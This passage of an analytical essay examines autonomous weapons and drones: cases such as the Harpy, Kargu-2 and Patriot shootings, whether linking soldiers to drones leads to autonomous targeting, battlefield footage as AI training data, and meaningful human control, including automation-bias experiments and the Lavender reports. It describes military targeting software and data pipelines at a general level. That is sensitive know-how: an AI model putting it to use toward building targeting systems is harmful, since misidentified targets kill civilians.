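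Counts of "AI drones" are hard to interpret because the label can mean anything from a simple tracker to software that searches for targets. Individual cases are more informative. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it attacks, could pursue a chosen target after the link to the operator failed. According to Just Security, operators still did most of the flying and gave up control only in the final dive.

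Ukraine used more capable software in Operation Spiderweb, its attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. Each drone could correct its course after losing radio contact, use its camera to identify and rank targets, and explode on impact. This falls between versions 2 and 5, since people chose the groups and software could apparently help choose targets within them. Parked bombers also suited the technology because they are large, don't move and look like little else nearby, which makes them much easier to identify than a truck behind a hill.

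Russia's V2U may go further. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area for a target, and dated its deployment to February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without a link to an operator. If so, it belongs in version 5. But the claim comes from Russia's enemy and is difficult to prove. Wreckage can show that a drone carried a camera, a powerful computer and recognition software, but it provides little evidence of what instructions the crew gave before launch.

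### Ship guns, the Harpy and the Kargu-2

Weapons that select their own targets predate the debate about them. Since 1980, the US Navy has fitted ships with the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. In automatic mode, it searches for approaching objects, determines whether they are threats, and fires. The crew must be able to leave these steps to the gun because a missile may come into range only seconds before it hits. The crew can also stop the gun, so it fits the Defense Department's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

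Few people object to the Phalanx, because it defends a ship at short range and its targets seldom have people aboard. It can still hit the wrong target. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at the cloud and hit the *Missouri* with several rounds.

The Harpy, an offensive weapon developed by the Israeli company IAI, dates from the early 1990s and is probably the clearest example of version 5. Its crew can launch it toward an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar signals and compares them with a stored library of enemy air-defence radars. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives at the source, and if the radar stops transmitting, it breaks off the attack. Its makers and users decide which signals belong in the library, but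 the weapon finds the individual radar. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon under all three definitions, although it doesn't use modern AI.

Many governments find the Harpy tolerable because it attacks only air-defence radars, which transmit a distinctive signal and which civilians don't own. A weapon that looks for trucks with a camera has to judge by appearance. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, is closer to this. Before a strike, it learns what types of target look like, and it then compares them with what its camera sees. Its users set the policy for secondary targets. Sari notes that such software relies on visible features as proxies for the legally important ones. For example, a truck's shape may show its model, but not whether it is carrying ammunition or flour.

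The best-known claim that an autonomous drone has hunted people concerns the Kargu-2, a small armed four-rotor drone made by the Turkish company STM. In 2021 a panel of experts reported to the UN Security Council that forces of the government in Tripoli had used it against supply convoys and retreating fighters during the war in Libya. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon and said its users had programmed it to attack without a data connection to an operator. Many journalists concluded that a machine had decided to kill people for the first time.

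The report doesn't establish that the Kargu-2 chose its own targets. An attack without a data connection fits version 2 as well as version 5, because a drone following a target its operator has marked doesn't need a link either. The panel did not document a specific strike in which the drone chose the target itself, or identify anyone killed that way. STM, a company with an obvious interest in the question, disputes that the drone was fully autonomous and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes.

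Better evidence would have to show what the operator did before launch and whether the software could switch targets. A log from the drone or its control station might record both, but film of the explosion would not, since versions 2 and 5 can look identical from outside.

### American programmes for autonomous drones

The Pentagon has bought drones under programs labeled autonomous for several years. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group later took over that work. The Pentagon now also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which still needed approval from Congress in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA.

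Anduril is prominent in these programmes as well as in SBMC. In 2026 it won a US Air Force contract for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a few weeks later the company presented an autonomous tiltrotor aircraft as a companion for Army helicopters. Anduril also advertises the Altius, which runs on Lattice, as a way for one operator to command a team of drones. Just Security also mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed jet skis that operate by themselves.

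Not all of these count as autonomous weapons. An uncrewed jet that keeps formation by itself but fires only when a pilot orders it to would be semi-autonomous, as would a jet ski that needs permission to shoot. The word "autonomous" in a programme's name usually refers to steering. Companies also have reason to use the word loosely, because they tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

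Just Security interprets Directive 3000.09 to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, and it found no reports to the contrary. But the Pentagon has not directly said that it doesn't use such weapons.

The definition is under review. In 2026 a White House memorandum called for faster use of AI in war and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The wording already matters outside the armed forces. In February the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute, partly over whether the military could use Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. If the update leaves "specific target group" as vague as it is now, one office could classify a swarm chasing scattered tanks as semi-autonomous while another classifies it as autonomous.

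## Whether the link is a step toward autonomous weapons

Since the early 1990s, writers have argued that armies connecting soldiers more closely to machines are preparing for machines that fight alone. It isn't obvious why goggles and headsets should lead to autonomous weapons, since they can leave the choice of targets to a person.

### Who makes the claim

The philosopher Manuel DeLanda made an early version of the argument in *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (1991). He imagined a robot historian that studied the origins of its own kind and regarded people as "industrious insects" that had merely pollinated another species. In its description of the book, Monoskop's *Manuel DeLanda* presents bombs and missiles with artificial perception as part of a "profound historical shift" in how people relate to machines.

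A reviewer for Techgnosis illustrated DeLanda's idea of the "predatory machine" with Gulf War video from the nose of a bomb diving into a roof, and felt that the bomb seemed to know what it was doing. But bombs that sent back live video, such as the American GBU-15, usually did so to let a crew member in an aircraft steer them, which made them more like FPV drones than predatory machines.

Chris Hables Gray focused more on the link itself in *Postmodern War* (1997). According to Mediamatic's *Postmodern War* (1998), he thought the new kind of war rested "above all on cyborg weapons systems", which combine people and machines. Eurozine's *Cyborg soldiers and militarised masculinities* quotes his description of the cyborg soldier as a "juncture of ideals, metals, chemicals, and people". A soldier in an SBMC headset fits that description. Unlike DeLanda's account, Gray's doesn't imply that the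 person eventually becomes unnecessary, because a cyborg is still partly a person.

Recent writers tend to focus on speed. A book extract in the Indian defence magazine FORCE predicts a "hyperwar" in which people give broad instructions and machines plan and adapt. A critic writing for Common Dreams fears the same outcome, and warns that as decision time shrinks, armies will be more tempted to remove people from those decisions. *The Singleton Paradox*, an article from Marine Corps University, describes a gradual shift from direct control of weapons to teams in which machines may come to dominate.

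None of these statements is about headsets in particular. Together they suggest an argument with four premises:

1. The link between soldiers and drones brings in the sensors, networks and software that an autonomous weapon needs.
2. The person then becomes the slowest part of the system and the easiest to cut off.
3. Operators' recorded video and decisions train software that can replace them.
4. Rivalry between armies rewards whoever removes the person first.

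The claim that the link is a step toward autonomous weapons can mean three things. It can mean that the link causes armies to build more autonomous weapons, or to build them sooner, than they otherwise would. It can mean that nobody can build autonomous weapons without the link. Or it can mean only that armies usually have linked drones before autonomous ones, though they may never build the latter. A single autonomous weapon built without the link would disprove the second claim, but the link could still speed up the development of others.

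### Shared equipment

An FPV drone already has most of the parts of a small autonomous weapon, including a camera, a flight computer and an explosive charge. Ukrainian companies sell much of the rest as a module, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews and describes the situation at the end of 2024. The module is a small chip with software for recognising targets or steering toward them, and sometimes has its own camera. An army can fit such modules to FPV drones, long-range drones and the gun turrets of ground robots.

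However, an autonomous drone can do without the goggles, the video transmitter and the command radio, and the pilot's camera may not be good enough for it. CSIS reports that recognition software could lock on to targets at an average of one kilometre in combat. At that distance, a truck would be about two pixels wide on the cheap wide-angle camera described earlier. Drones that can lock on from so far away must have a better camera or a narrower lens, which a pilot flying close to the target may not need.

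The premise is stronger for headsets that let a soldier command drones without flying them. Those headsets depend on software such as Lattice to detect and label objects and direct drones, and an autonomous weapon needs similar software. If that software can also start an attack, removing the need for the soldier's approval may require only a change of settings. With ordinary goggles, the pilot does nearly all of this work, so there is much less software to reuse.

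Autonomous weapons do not generally require the link. The Harpy, for example, finds radars by their signals. Cheap drones that find targets by camera depend on the link more, because FPV production supplies millions of suitable airframes. That dependence is economic, since an engineer could build such a drone without a pilot from the start.

### The slow and vulnerable operator

The American Security Project, a research organisation in Washington, writes that "human loops are vulnerable; digital loops are fast and flexible." People can be too slow, and an enemy can cut them off, but these problems have different solutions.

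FPV attacks are rarely slow because of the pilot's decision. In the best conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike. If the pilot spent ten seconds deciding whether to hit the target, software that decided instantly would save about 1% of the time. Not having to wait for a radio frequency would have saved the team far more.

Speed matters more when the target is coming toward the defender, as with the missiles that the Phalanx shoots down. Ukraine's interceptor drones face the same problem with slower targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that one developer can automate 95% of the process of intercepting an enemy drone. The ministry doesn't explain what the other 5% is. If it includes the decision to attack, a person still makes the choice that matters most for the definitions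 of autonomous weapons.

Jamming gives armies a stronger reason to want autonomy. The Canary (2026), a British news outlet critical of the project, quotes the British Army's view that enemies have learned to block signals between drones and pilots, and that "AI-powered swarms can help get around this problem". This supports the view that the link leads to autonomous weapons, but the demand for autonomy comes from the link's failures, so a more reliable link would reduce it.

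A broken link does not always require software to choose the target. If the link lasts until the pilot has marked a target, terminal guidance can steer the drone the rest of the way. If jammers cut the link earlier, the army can control the drone through a cable, relay the signal through another drone, or let software search for a target. Only the last option requires the drone to choose its own target.

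Software can also make up for a shortage of skilled pilots. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while the basic Ukrainian piloting course lasts about five weeks. But a person still operates the drone, so the shortage better explains why armies automate flying than why they would automate the decision to attack.

An article in War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, traces the American policy of keeping a human in the loop partly to a belief in human intuition. To the extent that the policy rests on that belief, better software could undermine the policy even where people are fast enough and in contact.

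### Battlefield footage as training data

Software learns to recognise tanks from examples. People draw boxes around the objects in many pictures and label them. The software then predicts the labels, and a training program adjusts it to reduce its errors. Drone crews already produce the pictures, because pilots need the video.

Developers built the Ukrainian system OCHI in 2022 to show commanders video from all nearby drone crews on one screen, and only later realised that the video was worth storing as a record of the war. Hunder (2024) reported in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* that by December 2024 OCHI served more than 15,000 crews, had collected two million hours of video and was adding five or six terabytes a day. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, called the footage "food for the AI". This is good evidence that linking soldiers and drones leads to autonomous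 weapons, since a link built for another purpose produced footage for training AI that might replace the crews.

Ukraine's defence ministry has a separate collection, Avengers Labs. According to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, it contains five million labelled frames of targets such as tanks, artillery, infantry and drones. Most of its data comes from DELTA, the system where crews upload videos to claim points for their hits. The points scheme therefore gives crews a reason to supply footage that could train software, even if they don't care about training it.

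At 30 frames a second, five million frames would make about 46 hours of continuous video, a tiny fraction of OCHI's two million hours. But the labelled collection is more valuable than this comparison suggests, because frames from thousands of flights are much more varied than 46 hours of a single flight. Totals in hours can also mislead because filming is easy, and most of the work is choosing and labelling useful frames.

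Ukraine opened the ministry's AI tools to outside developers on 12 March 2026, through Resolution No. 310. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary by the law firm Asters, sets out the terms. Companies apply by letter, and the ministry has 30 days to review each application. Applicants must have no links to Russia and be under no sanctions. Ukrainian companies receive non-exclusive rights at no charge. Developers can train and test models on the platform but may not copy the footage.

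Foreign defence authorities can gain access through a treaty or another agreement. *How Ukraine is transforming its battlefield data* (Macaulay, 2026) noted that it was unclear what Ukraine would charge. Readers of news coverage can easily miss the restriction on copying. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) described the arrangement as "direct access" to the footage, which the resolution expressly forbids.

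Britain became the first foreign partner on 24 August 2026. In return, the UK government promised help from British universities, researchers and companies (*New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*). According to DroneXL (2026), Britain's permission for the missile-maker MBDA to share classified information was also part of what Britain gave in return.

A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The ministry particularly wanted technology that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation fails. The companies see anonymised data after a delay and cannot download it. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target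 identification functions". Some of the work is unrelated to drones, such as a British trial that uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect military bases.

Other collections are growing. By June 2026 more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using Brave1 Dataroom, which the government built with Palantir. It includes pictures of aerial targets for training interceptors. The American company Enabled Intelligence offers more than half a million hours of labelled Ukrainian footage to approved users in Ukraine and NATO countries, including the United States. Its chief executive did not reveal where the footage came from, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (2026).

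The footage can train software to recognise things in conditions that are hard to simulate, such as smoke, bad weather and improvised camouflage. It can also train software on how people and vehicles move. UNITED24 Media mentions videos of a soldier jumping and a driver swerving to avoid a drone.

Ukraine's defence ministry claims that software trained on the Avengers data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. The ministry doesn't explain how it tested this or how often the software raises false alarms. Suppose the software scans 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them military. If it detects 70% of those, it finds 35. If it also mislabels 5% of the other 950 as military, it adds about 48 false alarms, and more than half of its reports are wrong. That share would be much lower on a stretch of front with no civilian traffic, so software that is useful there could be dangerous where civilians are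 present.

The footage is less useful for teaching software to fly. Software can learn to copy a pilot if it has both the picture and the command the pilot gave in response. The labels Enabled Intelligence described cover objects and activity on the ground, and it did not mention the pilot's stick movements. Engineers could estimate some of the steering from the way the picture moves. Macaulay compares Ukraine's two million hours with the amount developers of self-driving cars need, but those developers can record a driver's steering and braking along with the video.

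Learning when to attack is even harder for software. Video can show a crew hitting a truck, but not why a commander asked for the strike or what a reconnaissance drone saw beforehand. Crews also have little reason to upload video of attacks they called off, since they earn points for hits. Software trained on their uploads would therefore have few examples of trucks that crews were right to spare.

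A headset like the one Anduril describes could help fill this gap by recording what the soldier asked for, what the display showed and whether a commander approved the strike. An army that kept those records, including the refusals, would have examples of decisions and some of the evidence behind them. This would make the headset more useful than goggles for training software to replace people. The software would also learn any bad habits of the people it copied, such as approving strikes too quickly.

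Armies can train even recognition models without a huge archive from linked drones. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, sometimes with pictures from social media, because cheap chips can't run large models. But armies still need new examples as the enemy changes its camouflage. A drone without a working video link sends none back, so an army that gave up all its linked drones would lose an important source of training data.

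### Rivalry between armies

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said "We must outperform Russia in every technological cycle" when he announced that Ukraine was opening its battlefield data to allies' AI models. He also wanted autonomous systems to play a larger part in the war, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) quote his remark in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* and argue that Ukraine is using its data as strategic leverage.

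In October 2026 Russia announced a similar platform. Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) reports that more than 40 organisations have joined it. Sputnik is Russian state media, so the number may be too high, but the announcement shows that Russia wants to be seen competing.

Two armies could enter such a race if letting drones choose their targets makes the drones more effective. Each army then gains by doing it, whatever the other does, so both may do it even if they would prefer a war in which neither did. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because neither army can easily tell from wreckage or video whether the other's drones need a person's approval.

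This reasoning depends on autonomy making drones more effective, which it does not do if the software attacks an army's own trucks or wastes drones on wrecks. CSIS concluded that fully autonomous systems were not yet on the battlefield at the end of 2024, almost three years into the full-scale war, mainly because the technology was not good enough. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, equal to about one in 200 of the nearly two million drones it built. Competition had also produced the fibre-optic drone, which a person still steers.

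The software has had time to improve since then, and Ukraine's government now wants every drone at the front to have computer vision and AI. That could mean only simple trackers. But if most drones can recognise targets, an army under pressure could make many of them autonomous without replacing the aircraft. Macaulay cites a warning from Margarita Konaev of Georgetown University that the risk of unintended escalation grows as machines take a larger part in targeting decisions. Rivals may adopt such systems before they recognise this risk.

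Rivalry between militaries is a plausible cause of autonomous weapons, with or without virtual-reality interfaces. Faster anti-ship missiles, for example, gave navies a reason to build automatic guns that had nothing to do with immersive displays. The link between soldiers and drones can still make it easier to respond to a rival, because it supplies equipment and data.

### When a better link replaces autonomy

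The main counterargument is that armies turn to autonomy when people can't do the job remotely, so a better link should reduce the need for it. Fibre-optic cables are the clearest example, since many pilots who could keep steering through them saw little need for terminal guidance.

An attack near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, in December 2024 also supports this view. Ukrainian forces sent dozens of ground robots and FPV drones against Russian positions, with no infantry. The robots cleared mines and fired machine guns, but people steered them remotely. CSIS describes Ukraine's central aim as removing soldiers from direct combat, and a good link can do that while soldiers still make the decisions.

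History also supports the opposing argument. Some torpedoes in the Second World War steered themselves toward the sound of a ship, and the Phalanx and the Harpy came later. None of these weapons needed VR or an operator watching live video. Engineers could make them autonomous early because their sensors only had to detect something simple, such as a noise, an approaching object or a radar signal. If autonomous weapons can appear without the link, the link isn't a precondition for them, and if they appear after it, that is weak evidence that the link caused them.

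These examples are less relevant to drones that use cameras to hunt trucks or people, which are the kind that worry many critics. Such drones have to interpret images, and linked drones have produced many images to learn from. The claim that linking leads to autonomous weapons is therefore more plausible for camera-guided weapons than for the Harpy's successors.

A headset's effect on the demand for autonomy also depends on how many drones its wearer controls. With a single drone, the headset reduces that demand, because a better view helps the pilot do work that software might otherwise do. But giving one soldier 20 drones increases it, because the number of drones a person can control depends mainly on how long each can operate without attention.

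At first, controlling 20 drones mainly requires them to fly more autonomously, but it can also create pressure to automate decisions about targets. If each drone finds one possible target every five minutes, the soldier receives four a minute and has at most 15 seconds to consider each. The army could assign more people, use fewer drones or let the software approve some targets. A headset that makes it practical for one soldier to command 20 drones could therefore help bring about autonomous targeting, even if its designers meant to keep a person in charge.

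### Where the sequence could stop

A linked weapon need not be followed by an autonomous version of itself. Twenty-five years after the Predator's first strike, crews still decide when its successor, the Reaper, fires. The American military had enough trained crews and mostly used these aircraft against enemies that couldn't jam them heavily. Ukraine has had neither advantage, which may explain why it is moving further toward autonomy. This favours the view that the link is a stage toward autonomy, since both militaries had the link but faced different reasons to go beyond it.

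Ukraine's defence ministry lists two common uses for models trained on the Avengers data. One is terminal guidance, and the other is having a drone enter an area, detect a target and act "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry says such uses gradually reduce reliance on continuous manual control.

It doesn't specify whether the "mission logic" includes a person's approval. If the drone reports the target and waits for approval, a person is still in the loop, but if it attacks without approval, it is an autonomous weapon under all three definitions. The officials CSIS interviewed wanted as much autonomy as possible short of the decision to attack, which they expected people to keep making.

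An army could also choose different stopping points for different targets. It might require approval for strikes on vehicles and people but let interceptors attack drones without it, because a mistake there is less likely to kill someone. But the Avengers data covers both kinds of target, and companies can use it to train software for either. An army with both kinds of software would have to maintain the distinction through orders and settings.

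## Whether a soldier's approval amounts to control

An army can try to keep people in charge of its drones by requiring a soldier to approve every strike, which puts the soldier "in the loop". A soldier wearing an augmented-reality headset might approve a strike by looking steadily at a marker or tapping a button. But the soldier can do this without knowing what the marker stands for, and the drone will still attack. Many critics and governments therefore demand "meaningful human control", which roughly means that people must understand, decide on and be able to intervene in the use of force.

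### What makes an approval a decision

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define this kind of control precisely enough for engineers to design for it. They begin with ways a person can be in the loop without having control. The person may have too little information or too few options, like someone whose job is to push a button whenever a light goes on. The person may also be unable to respond properly under pressure, or may misjudge what the equipment can do.

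Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help someone in the street, yet stay indoors because his fear doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people, the software and the weapon as parts of one such process, and set two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

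The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what it would do if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf.

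Suppose a headset marks a vehicle as a military truck, the soldier taps to approve, and the vehicle is a military truck. Even though the result was correct, the soldier had control only if they would probably have refused if the vehicle had been a farmer's lorry, or if children had been standing beside it. If the picture is too small to show such differences and the soldier approves whatever the software marks, the approval is no check on the software.

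The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. This person doesn't have to be acting at the moment of the strike. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible because they decided to drink before driving.

A soldier who approves by tapping may know who will get the blame but not how often the labels are wrong. The programmers may know the error rate but assume that soldiers will catch the errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split between programmers and commanders, and conclude that nobody meets the condition in such cases, because the same person must have both kinds of understanding. They also think users have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do,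 and designers a duty to make this check feasible. A soldier with a headset would need to know before a patrol how old a marker can be, which vehicles the software confuses, and whether a refusal reaches the drone in time.

These conditions don't set a required level of reliability, because that depends on how the system is used. They also don't guarantee that an attack is right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, and is guilty because of that control.

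They don't set a minimum time for an approval either. Ten seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in an open field from a clear picture, but not to establish that a man belongs to an armed group, because the evidence for that comes from intercepted calls and informants' reports rather than his appearance. The Lieber Institute similarly points out that facial recognition can confirm who someone is but not whether that person is a civilian or has stopped fighting. At the least, the soldier needs time to look at evidence other than the software's label, notice a reason to refuse, and stop the strike.

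Armies have been reducing the human effort behind each target. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes American units that used the Maven Smart System, software for finding and identifying targets. With 20 people, they matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with more than 2,000 support staff. Much of the work that disappeared was probably clerical. But each of the 20 is now responsible for about 100 times as much, and some of the people they replaced must occasionally have noticed mistakes.

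### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. If this bias is strong, soldiers will approve bad targets even when they have time to refuse them. Psychologists also describe the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which the picture was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The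 researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Background combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate it, while people who know more have also learned its limits.

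The differences are modest, and few people were at the top of the scale, with only 25 participants answering both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have little reason to prefer their own guess to advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who is easily swayed by advice than of who is wrong to follow it. The practice scores also suggest that more time does little to help people who lack the skill to identify the aircraft.

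In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they measured errors directly, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all these rounds, including those with correct advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, about 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of the comparison group's followed it.

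The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. That figure is harder to accept. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets played five each, and 44% of those included advice, giving about 519). The 516 rounds therefore seem to include some in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, and cadets who kept a correct answer in those rounds did not reject any advice.

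The result for wrong advice is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training protects soldiers in combat. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. A difference remains after the model adjusts for this, but this doesn't identify the cause. The cadets also took the survey for a small amount of course credit, without enemy fire or pressure to produce more targets. The experiment couldn't measure what people miss when software fails to alert them, such as an ambulance that has no marker.

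More accurate software may make soldiers less likely to catch its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose software mislabels 10% of targets and soldiers catch half of the mistakes, so 5% of targets are approved in error. If an improved version mislabels only 1% and soldiers stop checking, 1% are approved in error. The army makes fewer mistakes, but the soldiers' approval no longer prevents any.

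Soldiers can also make mistakes by distrusting a machine. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. An officer who overrules software is exercising judgement, but may be wrong when the software is right.

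### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in late March and a US Navy F/A-18 in early April. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the three men killed as Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

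A Patriot crew can use an automatic mode or a semi-automatic mode in which a person decides whether to fire. Horowitz and Kahn write that the Army's established practice favoured the automated settings. The crews had an understandable reason to trust them, since a ballistic missile arrives within minutes and a crew that hesitates may be killed. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the campaign, including nine ballistic missiles that they engaged successfully.

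But the sky over Iraq contained very few enemy missiles and a huge number of friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, which counted nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which sounds very reliable. Yet two of the 11 targets were friendly, or 18%. (Many of the sorties never came near a Patriot battery, so the error rate for those that did must have been higher.)

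An operator deciding whether to fire needs the second number. False alarms matter more when real targets are rare, such as when software looks for military trucks among civilian traffic. A system that deserves an operator's trust during a missile attack therefore might not deserve it on a quiet night with hundreds of friendly jets overhead.

The crews were also poorly prepared to disagree with the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied". SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board concluded the Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The board also blamed the poor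 equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the inability to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

Requiring an operator to approve each launch would have helped only if the operator could find out that the symbol on the screen was a Tornado. CNAS (2017), an American defence research institute, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. About ten years after the shootings, DOT&E found that training still didn't prepare operators for complex engagements.

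### Lavender and the 20-second check

Patriot crews had to decide quickly because a missile might have been coming toward them. The Israeli military had no such reason to hurry its approvals when it used Lavender, a system that helped it choose people to kill in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a report for +972 Magazine, is based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the war's first weeks. They also said the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the intelligence behind each name.

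One officer called the people involved a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to Ynetnews, sources said the intelligence unit had estimated the system's accuracy at 90% from a random sample, and the military then approved its extensive use.

If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Checking that a target was male would catch the women among them, but not a civilian man, such as one who had taken over a militant's old phone. On this account, the approval fails the tracking condition almost completely, because the officer would have approved the strike whether or not the man was a militant.

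Analysts could also have checked more carefully. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each they take about 12,300 hours, which 30 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in just over seven weeks. Twenty minutes might still be too short for a hard case. The software made fast approval tempting, but the speed was a choice about staff and priorities.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the account, telling the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

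The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) pointed out. In both, software combines information and a person reviews the result. The IDF describes the review its rules require, while the officers describe what they say happened, so the rules could exist even if people ignored them. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders can't easily check either account. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would settle much of the dispute.

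Nobody involved claims that Lavender fired a weapon. In a later article, +972 Magazine itself said that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons, and it quoted experts who blamed human decisions about how to use the software. Lavender would therefore not meet the definitions of an autonomous weapon, even if every allegation about it is true.

### What a display highlights, hides and ranks

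Soldiers who approve strikes through a headset can judge only what it shows them, so its designers influence their decisions. A bright marker draws the eye to one object and away from others. Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull tested this with see-through helmet displays in *Target Cueing in Visual Search* (1999). Participants searched a landscape for hidden targets while the display pointed some of them out. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones. This tendency was weaker when the cues lined up with the landscape, and weaker still with a hand-held display, which partly supports Smack's decision to put its display on the wrist.

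Designers also decide what to leave out. Recognition software usually produces several possible labels with a score for each. It might give 55% to "military truck" and 40% to "civilian lorry". If the headset shows only the first label, it looks like a fact, and the soldier can't see that the scores were close. A marker can also hide how old a picture is or how many sensors the marker is based on.

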